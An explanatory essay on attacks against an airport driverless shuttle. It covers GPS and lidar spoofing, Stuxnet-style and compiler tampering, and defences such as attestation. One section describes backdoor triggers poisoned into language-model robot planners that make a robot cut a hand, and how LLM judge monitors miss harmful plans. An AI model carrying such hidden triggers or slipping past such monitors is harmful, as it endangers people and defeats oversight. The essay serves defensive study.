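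Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. If the receiver's clock is one microsecond fast, every satellite seems 300 metres further away than it is. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock error, and needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for them.

A spoofer broadcasts imitations of these signals. If an imitation arrives one microsecond later than the genuine signal would, the calculated range to that satellite grows by 300 metres. Delaying every signal equally makes the receiver's time wrong but doesn't change its calculated position, because the calculation treats a shared delay as a clock error. To shift the position, the attacker has to delay the signals by different amounts.

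A spoofed GPS signal can also do damage by giving a receiver the wrong time. *Evaluation of Smart Grid and Civilian UAV Vulnerability to GPS Spoofing Attacks* describes how a University of Texas team precisely controlled the time on a GPS clock receiver from a distance. Electricity companies use such receivers in devices that measure the state of the grid, so an attacker could falsify the measurements without going near the equipment.

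Civil GPS signals can be imitated because their format is public and, as the Scientific American article *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explains, they carry no authentication, so nothing in them proves where they came from. They are also very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. A good imitation still takes skill. The Texas team estimated in *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could have built a sophisticated spoofer from scratch in a year, and that a cheap commercial signal simulator would be enough to confuse a drone.

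### The University of Texas drone tests

In December 2011, a CIA surveillance drone went missing and turned up nearly intact on Iranian television. An Iranian engineer said he and others had captured it by spoofing its GPS. The Texas team doubted this because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, but they wondered how hard it would be to do the same to a civilian drone.

On 19 June 2012, a university team tested a spoofing attack at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was an unmodified $80,000 helicopter drone of a kind that police forces use. As it hovered less than 20 metres above the ground, the team broadcast counterfeit GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. At first these matched the genuine signals almost exactly. Once the receiver was following them, the team changed them so that the drone seemed to be rising, and the autopilot responded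 by descending. According to WNCG, the university's wireless research group (2012), a safety pilot took manual control just before the drone would have hit the ground.

The drone's designers had partly guarded against bad GPS altitudes, though probably not with attackers in mind. Its navigation software took altitude from an altimeter instead of GPS. But it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next altitude, and this was enough for the team to force the drone down. An engineer who checked only which sensor supplied the altitude would have missed this dependence on GPS.

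Kerns, Shepard and colleagues later set out the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They define a drone as captured when the spoofer can eventually dictate the position and speed that its navigation system calculates. A spoofer who has captured a drone may still control it poorly. They call the control in their field test "rudimentary" and report that it led to navigation errors from which the drone could not recover. Steering is hard because the attacker must continuously know the drone's true position to within metres and how its autopilot will react. For the shuttle, which has no safety pilot, this means that an attacker could force it off the road much more easily than take its passengers to a particular place.

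### When other sensors disagree

The drone depended heavily on GPS. A driverless car usually combines GPS with motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses so that software can match the surroundings to a stored map. The software weights each source by how certain it seems, so many engineers expected that false GPS signals alone could not shift the car's estimated position very far.

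In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this expectation on the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese platform for driverless cars. They first calculated the worst that false GPS signals could do at different points in a recorded drive. In 71% of cases, even the worst attack moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres. An attacker would need to move it by more than 90 centimetres to push the car off the road, and by about 2.4 metres to push it into the wrong lane, so the extra sensors did protect the car in most cases.

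In a few cases, the error passed two metres and grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues traced these cases to moments when sensor noise and the software's own inaccuracies made it unusually uncertain about its position. The software then gave GPS more weight, so the false signal shifted its estimate towards the false position. The lidar's correct readings then disagreed with the estimate, and the software rejected them as errors. The team call this a take-over effect.

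On each of six recorded drives, an attack designed to wait for such moments pushed the car off the road at least 97% of the time and pushed it the wrong way at least 91.3% of the time. It took less than 35 seconds on average and up to two minutes. Those rates assume the attacker uses the best settings for each drive. With settings chosen beforehand, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The team tested the attack on recordings and did not spoof a car on a public road, but the success rates changed by less than four percentage points when they accounted for the car's own steering corrections.

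Random tests would mostly have missed the software's weak moments because they are uncommon. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) continues this work by examining how a car's motion affects GPS spoofing, including when it cruises on a straight road, pulls away from a standstill or accelerates out of a turn. A shuttle that stops at the terminal every few minutes pulls away from a standstill far more often than a car on a motorway.

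Perfect obstacle detection would not necessarily stop the car from driving off an embankment either. Shen and colleagues point out that in these cars the perception software looks for obstacles, while the localisation software alone determines whether the car is leaving its lane.

### Spoofed flights and ships

Satellite navigation is also the area with the best evidence of spoofing outside the laboratory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), both count spoofing separately from jamming. ICAO's figures appear in EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026), which also gives an estimate from a separate working group on spoofing.

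| Source | Period | Jamming | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, in EconoTimes | January 2023 to September 2024 | 25,756 reports, up 58% | 10,497 reports, up 375% |
| Working group, in EconoTimes | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | No figure | About 41,000 flights |
| IATA | 2025 compared with 2023 | Reports up 67% | Reports up 193% |

Jamming is more common in ICAO's count, but spoofing is growing faster in both series. The absolute numbers are much less certain than the trend. The working group's estimate of spoofed flights in one month is almost four times the number of spoofing reports ICAO counted in 21 months. The two used different data, but the gap suggests that most spoofed flights are never reported.

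Other widely quoted figures count lost GPS signals. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) gives IATA's estimate of 59 losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Such figures are poor evidence about spoofing, because a successfully spoofed receiver still has a signal. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world* (2026), Nick Careen of IATA stresses that crews can navigate without GPS, and wants airports to keep their older ground-based radio beacons for this reason.

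Large ships continually broadcast their GPS positions to each other, which provides a different kind of evidence. Raymaker and colleagues analysed these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for impossible voyages, in which a ship seemed to cross land, exceed 60 knots or jump more than five kilometres from its expected course. One such ship might have a broken transmitter or a crew that is faking its position. If many ships in the same area report impossible positions at the same time, it is more likely that a transmitter is sending them all false GPS signals.

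They found 31 persistent trouble spots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed there for more than five weeks. The same pattern had appeared at the same place in January, so a warning had been possible. The method finds only crude attacks that affect a whole area. It would miss someone who led a single ship gently off course, as the Texas team might have done, so 22 is a minimum.

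Interference with satellite navigation at sea has continued in 2026, although the latest reports do not always separate spoofing from jamming. In August, *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (UKMTO, 2026), from the British body that monitors merchant shipping near the Gulf, stated that reports of interference were below their March peak, without separating the two. Two reports from November concern jamming, so their figures should not be counted as spoofing. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) reported that suspected jamming had disrupted GPS that month on dozens of aircraft in and around Dutch airspace.

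Even good data may not show whether anyone meant to deceive. On 29 January 2026, at least seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, broadcast positions that jumped about, and one container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe the jumps as consistent with spoofing but think the most likely source was a scheduled GPS test at a nearby sea range. All the ships reached port safely, but navigators had to deal with the same false positions whether an enemy or a test caused them.

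### Lidar, cameras and road signs

Lidar has a similar weakness to satellite positioning because it also calculates distance from time. It sends out a laser pulse and times the reflection. Since the pulse travels out and back, one microsecond corresponds to a distance of 150 metres. If an attacker's laser produces a false reflection, the lidar records a point in empty space, and enough false points can look like an obstacle.

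An attacker can deceive a camera by projecting an image in front of it or showing it a picture. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who tries to stop a car by making its camera detect a "ghost" obstacle. Whether this works depends on how the car responds. A cautious car slows down and eventually stops, but a car tuned to keep traffic moving steers around the ghost, so the attacker would have to fake an obstruction across several lanes. Testing the camera alone therefore cannot establish how dangerous the deception is. The analysis is a mathematical model with assumed probabilities of success, so it does not show how often the attack would work on real cars.

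Attackers can alter road signs without electronics. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier misread it in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. That classifier was a research model, though. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested commercial cars against published attacks and found much lower overall success than the earlier research suggested. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but the attacks did not carry over well to others.

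Wang and colleagues think that one reason is memory. Many commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it, until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore fool the camera during the whole approach, since one correct reading is enough. The same feature helps an attacker who wants to add a sign, because one false reading may be enough. (Whether a human driver would notice the stickers is a separate matter, which psychologists have tested.)

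The stickers are hard to fit into the definition of spoofing because nobody forged the light that reached the camera. It came from a real sign with real stickers on it. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) give a similar example with lidar in *Invisible but Detected*, where they used mirror-like sheets to deflect laser pulses away from the sensor. The lidar correctly recorded that no light came back, which left a gap in its data. Solid objects leave similar gaps behind them, like shadows, so the detection software reported an object where there was none.

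These cases fit the definition if it covers false identities as well as false signals. Someone has passed off a mirror as the shadow of a solid object, or a home-made sign as one that the road authority put up. A traffic cone that a prankster leaves in front of the shuttle is harder to classify. Every sensor will correctly report a cone, and only the implication that somebody with authority wants traffic to stop is false. An advertisement that shows a life-size pedestrian can cause the same mistake without an attacker, in which case it is an ordinary perception error. Written instructions that a machine reads in a scene and obeys are better understood as unauthorised control.

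The classification matters in practice because some defences work only against forgery. Checking a signal's origin will not help against a mirror, and adding sensors will not help against a real cone. The shuttle needs other information, such as a map of the permanent signs or word from control room staff who know whether anyone has closed the road.

### Proving where a signal came from

The most direct defence against spoofing is to make signals hard to forge. Since July 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a free service for this called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A satellite sends its navigation data with a short code calculated with a secret key, and releases the key shortly afterwards. The receiver checks that the data, code and key match. An attacker cannot calculate the right code for invented data in time, because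 the key is still secret when the code is due.

OSNMA authenticates the content of the message but not its time of arrival, and a receiver calculates its position from both. An attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it a moment later with the data, code and key intact. Each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to the measured distance to the satellite. Receivers can check for suspicious delays, but small ones are hard to distinguish from ordinary clock errors.

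In 2012, Shepard and colleagues had already described both options: putting the authentication in the navigation data, as Galileo does, or building it into the ranging signal, which receivers use to measure travel time. They preferred the second for GPS. They also reviewed methods that use no cryptography, each of which had a drawback. A meter that detects unusually strong signals will miss an imitation that is only slightly stronger than the original. A receiver can look for distortion where the true and false signals overlap, but reflections from buildings cause similar distortion. Extra antennas can check which direction the signals come from, but they make the receiver more expensive. The team concluded that no defence was foolproof, though several would make an attack much harder.

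Authentication also cannot stop a legitimate member of the network from deceiving the others. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) argues that proof of identity is not proof of trustworthiness, because a robot with valid credentials can still behave badly or send false reports. Some ships do not even have valid credentials. UKMTO's August overview marks as false the flags of five ships that had recently passed through the Strait of Hormuz, including flags of Senegal, Mali and the Comoros.

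Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated spoofing in a fleet of driverless taxis, using records of real taxi demand in San Francisco. Compromised taxis reported false positions close to waiting passengers, so the dispatcher assigned them the jobs, but they never arrived. Their identities were genuine, so identity checks would not have caught them. The team's monitor checked how plausible each reported position was and whether the taxi picked up its passengers. Small, coordinated falsifications were hard to detect from the position data alone, but the missed pickups revealed them. Service became stable again once the dispatcher stopped using the taxis that the monitor had caught. Such a monitor relies partly on the harm that a deception causes to detect it, which may be acceptable when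 the harm is a few missed pickups but not when it is collisions at an airport.

### How many sensors can be wrong

A shuttle can also compare its sensors with one another. Suppose three of them measure how far it has travelled from the terminal. The lidar gives 100 metres, the wheel counter gives 101 and the satellite receiver gives 180. The average, 127 metres, is far off whichever sensor is right, because one false reading has pulled it away from the other two. The median, or middle value, is 101 metres.

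The median is reliable here if at most one sensor is compromised and the others agree to within a metre or so. If the true distance were 180 metres, both the lidar and the wheel counter would have to be wrong, which the assumption rules out. The attacker can change the third reading to 500 or 5,000, and the median will still be 101.

Now suppose that the shuttle really is 180 metres from the terminal, and that one attacker has compromised both the lidar and the wheel counter and made them report 100 and 101. The software receives the same three numbers as before and calculates the same median, which is now wrong by 79 metres. No formula can fix this, because the same numbers fit both situations and the software has no other information.

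Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, proved a general version of this limit for systems whose state changes over time according to known linear equations. The attacker controls a fixed set of *q* of the system's *p* sensors and can make them report anything. Software can be sure of recovering the true state only if *q* is less than *p*/2. A system with three sensors can tolerate one that the attacker controls, and a system with five can tolerate two. A system with four can still tolerate only one, since two would be half of its sensors.

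An honest majority is necessary but may not be enough. Fawzi and colleagues' exact condition is that any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. Otherwise, an attacker could falsify half the sensors that distinguish the two states, and the readings would fit both equally well. A thermometer on the shuttle's roof therefore does not count towards the majority on position, because it reads the same at 100 metres as at 180.

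Software can detect that a sensor reading is false more easily than it can identify the correct one. In the example with two compromised sensors, the uncompromised satellite receiver still disagrees with them by 79 metres. The software cannot determine which position is correct, but it can detect the disagreement and stop the shuttle. As long as one useful sensor is uncompromised, a large enough false reading will cause a detectable disagreement. Stopping protects pedestrians, but it also allows an attacker who can create a disagreement to strand the passengers.

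The theorem's sensor count can also mislead a buyer. If the manufacturer fits three satellite receivers, one false transmission can deceive all of them, just as one transmitter in the Red Sea deceived many ships at once. The important number is how many separate attacks someone would need to carry out. The Apollo software had a different problem. Shen and colleagues attacked only one of its three kinds of sensor, which is within the theoretical limit, but the software combined the readings in a way that let the false one override a correct one. Its designers had aimed for accuracy in ordinary driving. A buyer considering a shuttle with several kinds of sensor should therefore ask what the software does when their readings conflict.

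### The picture and the world

Francos and colleagues distinguish a system's true state, where its vehicles really are, from its perceived state, where the reports place them. This distinction applies to every attack in which the software itself is sound. The planner bases its decisions on the perceived state, but the consequences depend on the true one. The Texas drone's autopilot responded correctly to the climb it detected, but the drone was not actually climbing, so the response made it fall.

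Spoofing removes one reason to trust a system, namely that its picture of the world is accurate. The safety manager's eighteen months of logs may still be good evidence that the shuttle brakes whenever its picture contains a pedestrian ahead, but they are no longer evidence that it will brake whenever a pedestrian is actually there, because the picture may be wrong.

The same false position can also mislead the people who are supposed to notice the error. A spoofed ship broadcasts it to nearby ships, and a spoofed shuttle would report it to the control room and save it in the log. An operator would see a dot moving along the road as expected, and an investigator who later read the log would find a normal trip. To detect the error, either of them would need evidence from outside the spoofed system, such as a fixed camera beside the road.

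## Tampering: changed software, data and models

Tampering changes the shuttle itself, so it is no longer the machine its engineers tested, whereas spoofing only falsifies its picture of the road. A shuttle has integrity when nobody has changed it without authority, and an intruder destroys that integrity by altering the braking software, the stored map or the trained model that recognises pedestrians.

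Most of the safety manager's reasons for trusting the shuttle depend on its integrity. Her argument includes a step so obvious that she may never have stated it:

1. Engineers tested a shuttle with certain software, data and models, and it braked for pedestrians.
2. The shuttle at the terminal this morning has the same software, data and models.
3. So it will brake for pedestrians this morning.

For an ordinary bus, step 2 needs little checking, because parts wear slowly and anyone who replaces the brakes needs tools and time. Software can change in seconds, and the vehicle looks and sounds the same afterwards. If a technician swapped one file last night, the manager's eighteen months of logs accurately describe the vehicle only as it was before the change. The logs are files too, so an intruder with enough access could rewrite them.

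Tampering can also happen before the tests. The manufacturer buys cameras, radio modules and software libraries from other companies, which have suppliers of their own, and someone could alter a part anywhere along this supply chain. The tested shuttle and the delivered one would then match, so step 2 would be true. But the tests could miss the alteration, because hidden code can stay inactive until a condition occurs that no test includes.

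### Thompson's compiler

An airport cannot rule out hidden code just by having experts read the source code, the text that programmers write. Thompson (1984) used his subverted compiler to show why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The shuttle runs an executable, the compiler's translation of the source code. The compiler is itself an executable, and its makers usually produced it by running an earlier version on the compiler's source code.

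Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, made the argument in three stages. He began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code, a well-known programming puzzle.

Next, he showed that a compiler's executable can contain information that its source code lacks. Suppose programmers want a new symbol to stand for character number 11. They write the number into the compiler's source code, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the number with the symbol itself, so that the number no longer appears anywhere in the source code. This circular definition works because the installed compiler already translates the symbol as 11 and passes this on to every later version.

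In the last stage, Thompson replaced the harmless number with a backdoor, a hidden way in. When his altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a secret password. It also added both alterations to any new compiler it compiled, using the self-copying method from the first stage. Thompson could then restore the original source code. Anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but recompiling everything from it with the altered compiler would add the backdoor again.

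Thompson rightly argued that source code is evidence about an executable only if the tools that built it are sound, and that reading the source cannot establish this. He also concluded that people cannot trust code they did not write entirely themselves. Taken literally, this is too strong, since nobody writes every program and designs every chip they use.

The trick also takes little code. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes running Thompson's original program, which has 99 lines plus a 20-line script. In the 1970s, Thompson let another group at Bell Labs take a copy of the altered compiler. They noticed a problem only because a bug, which a more careful attacker would have avoided, made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

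At the shuttle's manufacturer, such a compiler could add code to the braking software of all 10,000 vehicles while reviewers approved clean source code. Real attackers have done much the same in simpler ways. In 2020, intruders at the American software company SolarWinds planted a program on the machines that built its network management product. During the build, the program replaced a source file with an altered version, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the resulting software as genuine, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

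### Compiling the compiler twice

The main reply to Thompson is a technique called diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer proposed it in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a formal proof that it works under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, the makers of a suspect compiler, A, say they built it by having it compile its own source code. A checker can test this as follows:

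1. Compile A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. Call the result B.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B will differ because T translates source code in its own way. But if A has not been tampered with, both are correct translations of the same source code, so they should behave identically and produce the same output when given the same code to compile. Compiling their own source with A produces A itself, and compiling it with B produces C, so C should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, T will not have copied it into B, so C will lack it and will not match A.

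T must compile this one program correctly and not contain the same backdoor, but it can be slow or have other flaws. As research!rsc explains, a match means that the two compilers are either both clean or both corrupt in the same way, and the second is unlikely if unconnected people wrote them. Wheeler demonstrated the technique on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and used in industry, and a small one that had been maliciously altered.

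A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. It is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that anyone tampered with the compiler. Some compilers write the time or a file name into their output, so two runs can produce different files even without tampering. Wheeler recommends first checking that A's makers can reproduce A by their own method, and found that they often cannot, for example because they have not recorded everything that went into it.

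Diverse double-compiling answers part of Thompson's argument. Instead of trusting one compiler, users make the much weaker assumption that two unrelated compilers do not share a backdoor. But, as Wheeler stresses, the technique shows only that an executable corresponds to its source code. If a resentful programmer has written malicious instructions into the source code, both compilers will carry them into the executable. Somebody still has to read the source code, but once the compiler has been checked, reading it gives useful evidence about what the shuttle will run.

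### Stuxnet and the operators' screens

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers ran the equipment. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that the attackers aimed to change the code on such controllers and hide the changes from the operators.

Communications of the ACM reports that Stuxnet supposedly crossed the plant's air gap on a contractor's USB stick, and that it used two stolen digital certificates to help embed itself. It then recorded operating data such as pressures, temperatures and rotor speeds while the centrifuges were running normally, and played the recording back during the attack. In one version, a 21-second recording played in a loop. The plant's own control program kept running but also received the recorded values, so nothing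 triggered its automatic alarms.

An engineer who suspected the controllers could have connected a computer and read their code, but Stuxnet had tampered with this check as well. Symantec's *Exploring Stuxnet’s PLC Infection Process* describes how Stuxnet intercepted requests to read from or write to a controller and hid the code it had added. The operators' two ways of checking the equipment, the readings and the program listing, seemed separate, but both passed through software that the attackers had altered.

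The broken centrifuges could not be hidden, but they could be explained without suspecting sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put normal failures at up to ten percent a year. At that rate, a typical Natanz cascade, a group of 164 centrifuges, would lose about one every three weeks. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, a major problem directly affected at least 11 cascades in one part of the plant. An operator who saw normal readings could reasonably have blamed a bad batch of parts.

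Before the attack, the operators had good reason to trust their screens, because the readings changed when the centrifuges did. Stuxnet broke this connection by making the readings look normal whatever the centrifuges were doing, so they were no longer evidence of the centrifuges' condition. A separate gauge with its own sensor and display might have revealed the attack.

Once the operators discovered the tampering, they had reason to distrust every past normal reading and to wonder whether each new breakage was sabotage. One interpretation is that this confusion was the main purpose of the tampering, since Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges and could have replaced the broken ones within months.

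### Triton and the last line of defence

In 2017, intruders tampered with the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such a system shuts the process down if a pressure or temperature passes a dangerous limit, using sensors and controllers separate from those that run the plant. The intruders' malware, known as Triton, let them put their own code into the safety controllers. The controllers have a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes.

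The attack came to light in August, when processors that check one another inside the safety controllers detected that their code did not match, and the controllers shut the plant down. Staff had treated a similar shutdown in June as an ordinary fault. Investigators from the security company FireEye thought the intruders had probably triggered the August shutdown unintentionally while working towards an attack that could cause physical damage.

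Operators accept the risks of a chemical plant partly because they expect the safety system to catch other failures. Suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure rise dangerously once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, an explosion should happen about once in 10,000 years. An intruder who disables the safety system raises the risk to once in ten years, and one who can also tamper with the ordinary controls can cause an explosion at a time they choose.

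Stuxnet gave operators false evidence, but the Saudi plant had hardly any daily evidence to falsify, because a safety system does nothing visible on a normal day. A working safety system and a disabled one look the same until an emergency. The same would be true of an emergency brake on the airport shuttle that acts only when the main software fails to stop the vehicle. The attendant could test the brake every morning by pushing a dummy into the road. This would catch an intruder who had already disabled the brake, but not one whose code was set to disable it in the afternoon.

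### Hidden triggers in trained models

A programmer can read the source code of an ordinary program, but nobody can reliably tell from the millions or billions of numbers in a trained model what it will do in every situation. A computer adjusts these numbers to fit a set of examples, so an attacker who slips false examples into the training data can change the model's behaviour without touching any code. The most dangerous result is a model that behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

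In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built such triggers into planners for household robots. These planners use a large language model to turn a request such as "make coffee" into a list of actions. The robot's owner typically rents the language model on a central server and adapts it to household work with a soft prompt, a small set of extra numbers. The team assumed that the attacker cannot alter the robot or the language model, but supplies the training examples for the soft prompt or carries out the training.

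The team trained soft prompts on 5,000 examples of household tasks. They copied a tenth of the examples, added a made-up trigger word to each copied request and replaced the correct plan with a harmful one, such as finding a knife, picking it up and cutting someone's hand. They did this with two trigger words, which an algorithm had chosen to make the attack effective, and repeated the experiment with seven language models.

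With a trigger in the request, the planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps, depending on the model and the word. Without one, the plans were between 99.4% and 100% free of such steps. The team also tested a physical robot arm with a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked it to serve an apple and added the trigger word, the arm put the apple on the cutting board, took the knife and cut the toy hand.

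Ordinary acceptance tests would not have exposed the tampering. Al Nahian and colleagues ran the plans for six harmless tasks in a household simulator, using five of the models, and each model's average success rate was slightly higher after the attack. Results on individual tasks varied a lot. One model's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. But a buyer would have no clean planner to compare with the tampered one.

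A tester who suspected a hidden trigger might do better by adding random words to requests. In a version with ten triggers, words that weren't triggers set off the harmful plan in up to 2.5% of cases. At the highest rate, if each attempt were independent, 100 requests would give the tester about a 92% chance of seeing at least one harmful plan. When the team picked the ten triggers without the algorithm, words that weren't triggers set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time, so a tester would catch a careless attacker almost at once.

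The experiments covered household tasks and fairly small, publicly released language models. The attacker also has to get the trigger word into a request, which may be easy with a robot that takes spoken orders from anyone but is hard with a shuttle that takes no requests from passengers. Triggers can also be physical. In *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons the operating data behind a low-level controller, the part of a machine that turns decisions into movements. A particular driving manoeuvre or a patch on the road can then activate the hidden behaviour, so the attacker may only need to drive in front of the vehicle.

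### A second model as judge

Triggers in a model are hard to find, so another approach is to check the model's output. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, uses a second language model to judge each plan before the robot carries it out. This is difficult because every step of a harmful plan can look innocent. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated chores, put the cup on a table and later serve coffee in it.

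To test six language models as judges, the team made harmful versions of 750 harmless household plans by inserting steps from 91 dangerous behaviours. In the hardest plans, five or more harmless steps separated the harmful ones. When given the whole plan at once, all six models were usually right when they flagged a plan as harmful, but they caught between 50.7% and 95.5% of the harmful plans.

The team's own method removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then has the judge assess one action at a time while keeping a running record of where everything is. This helped the three judges that had missed the most harmful plans. For the other three, it mainly produced false alarms:

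| Judge | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: step by step | Alarms that were correct: whole plan | Alarms that were correct: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

These judges treated some harmless actions as dangerous because they assessed each action separately. For example, they mistook walking towards a rubbish bin for the start of throwing something valuable away. An owner whose robot stops needlessly several times a day may well switch the judge off.

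Even the best judge missed about one harmful plan in 22, and an attacker who could practise against it would choose plans of the kind it missed. The team tested the judges on its own collection of plans, not the plans from the earlier attack, so the figures do not show how often a judge would have stopped the robot from cutting the toy hand. Altaweel and colleagues also assume that the judge is trustworthy. As with the second compiler, that assumption is most plausible if the judge comes from an unrelated source, because a supplier who poisoned the planner could have poisoned the judge too.

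### Signatures, boot checks and attestation

The shuttle's manufacturer can protect software against later changes by signing it. The manufacturer first calculates a hash, a short number computed from the whole file. Changing even one character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The manufacturer then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature and sends the signature with the file. The shuttle recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

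A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. That person may have had no right to use the key, as with Stuxnet's stolen certificates, or the file may already have been tampered with when they signed it, as with the updates SolarWinds sent its customers. An old version of the braking software with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the shuttle needs to refuse any version older than the one it has.

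Signature checks during an update don't stop an intruder who writes directly to the shuttle's storage, so secure boot repeats the checks whenever the shuttle starts. The first program to run, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, checks the signature on the next program and starts it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. The chain protects only the files it includes, so if it leaves out the map or the pedestrian model, an intruder can change that file and the shuttle will still start normally.

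Secure boot happens inside the shuttle, and the control room may want evidence that it has worked. In attestation, a device sends a cryptographic report of which software it is running. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. **Fresh challenge.** The control room sends the shuttle a random number that it has never used before.
2. **Measurement.** As the shuttle started up, each program calculated the hash of the next one before running it and passed the hash to a security chip. The chip combined each hash with its stored value and hashed the result to get a new stored value. The final value therefore depends on every program and on their order, and software that runs later cannot set it back.
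3. **Signature.** The chip signs the stored value and the random number together, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. **Comparison.** The control room checks the signature and the random number, then compares the stored value with a list of values for approved software.

Without the random number, an intruder could record a report from a healthy shuttle and resend it after tampering with the software, much as Stuxnet replayed normal readings. The separate chip matters because altered software could otherwise report whatever the intruder wanted. A technician alone with the shuttle for an hour might still extract the chip's key with laboratory equipment, though this is much harder than replacing a file.

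The measurement also records the software only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later exploits a flaw and changes the program in working memory, the stored value stays the same and the next report looks normal. Some systems measure parts of their memory again while running, but working memory changes constantly in normal use, so its correct hash is hard to predict.

When attestation works, it supports step 2 of the safety manager's argument, that this morning's shuttle has the same software as the tested one. It does not support step 1, because it shows only which code the shuttle loaded. The quality of that code depends on how people wrote, trained and tested it before they put its value on the approved list. If the manufacturer had unknowingly trained the pedestrian model on poisoned data, every shuttle with that model would pass attestation, and a shuttle with a clean replacement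 would fail.

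## Unauthorised control: who can give the machine orders

A shuttle with accurate sensors and exactly the software its engineers tested can still accept orders from someone with no right to give them. If its radio link accepts a stop order from anyone who sends one in the right format, a teenager in the car park could halt it without forging a position signal or changing a file. Every part of the shuttle would still be working as its designers intended.

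Control is the power to determine what a system does. Authority is the right to use that power, and it can come from ownership, a contract, a job or the law. Engineers use two checks to keep control with the people who have authority. Authentication establishes who is giving an order, for example with a password or digital signature. Authorisation establishes whether that person may give that order. At the airport, an operator's login authenticates him, and a list of permissions lets him stop a shuttle but not replace its braking software.

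A system must check who sent a command and whether that sender is allowed to give it, and either check can fail while the other works. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes Shark robot vacuums that identified themselves to a cloud service with genuine digital certificates. Anyone who extracted a certificate from one vacuum could use it to command others in the same region, because its permissions were too broad. A researcher bought two vacuums and took control of the second this way. On models with a camera, this included the live feed. The service could identify each certificate's owner, but it had no rule against one vacuum commanding another. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, says it has "completely addressed" the problem, and the researcher dates the fix to 20 July 2026.

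### Means and outcome

Spoofing and tampering can both lead to unauthorised control, but finding a place with no check is often easier.

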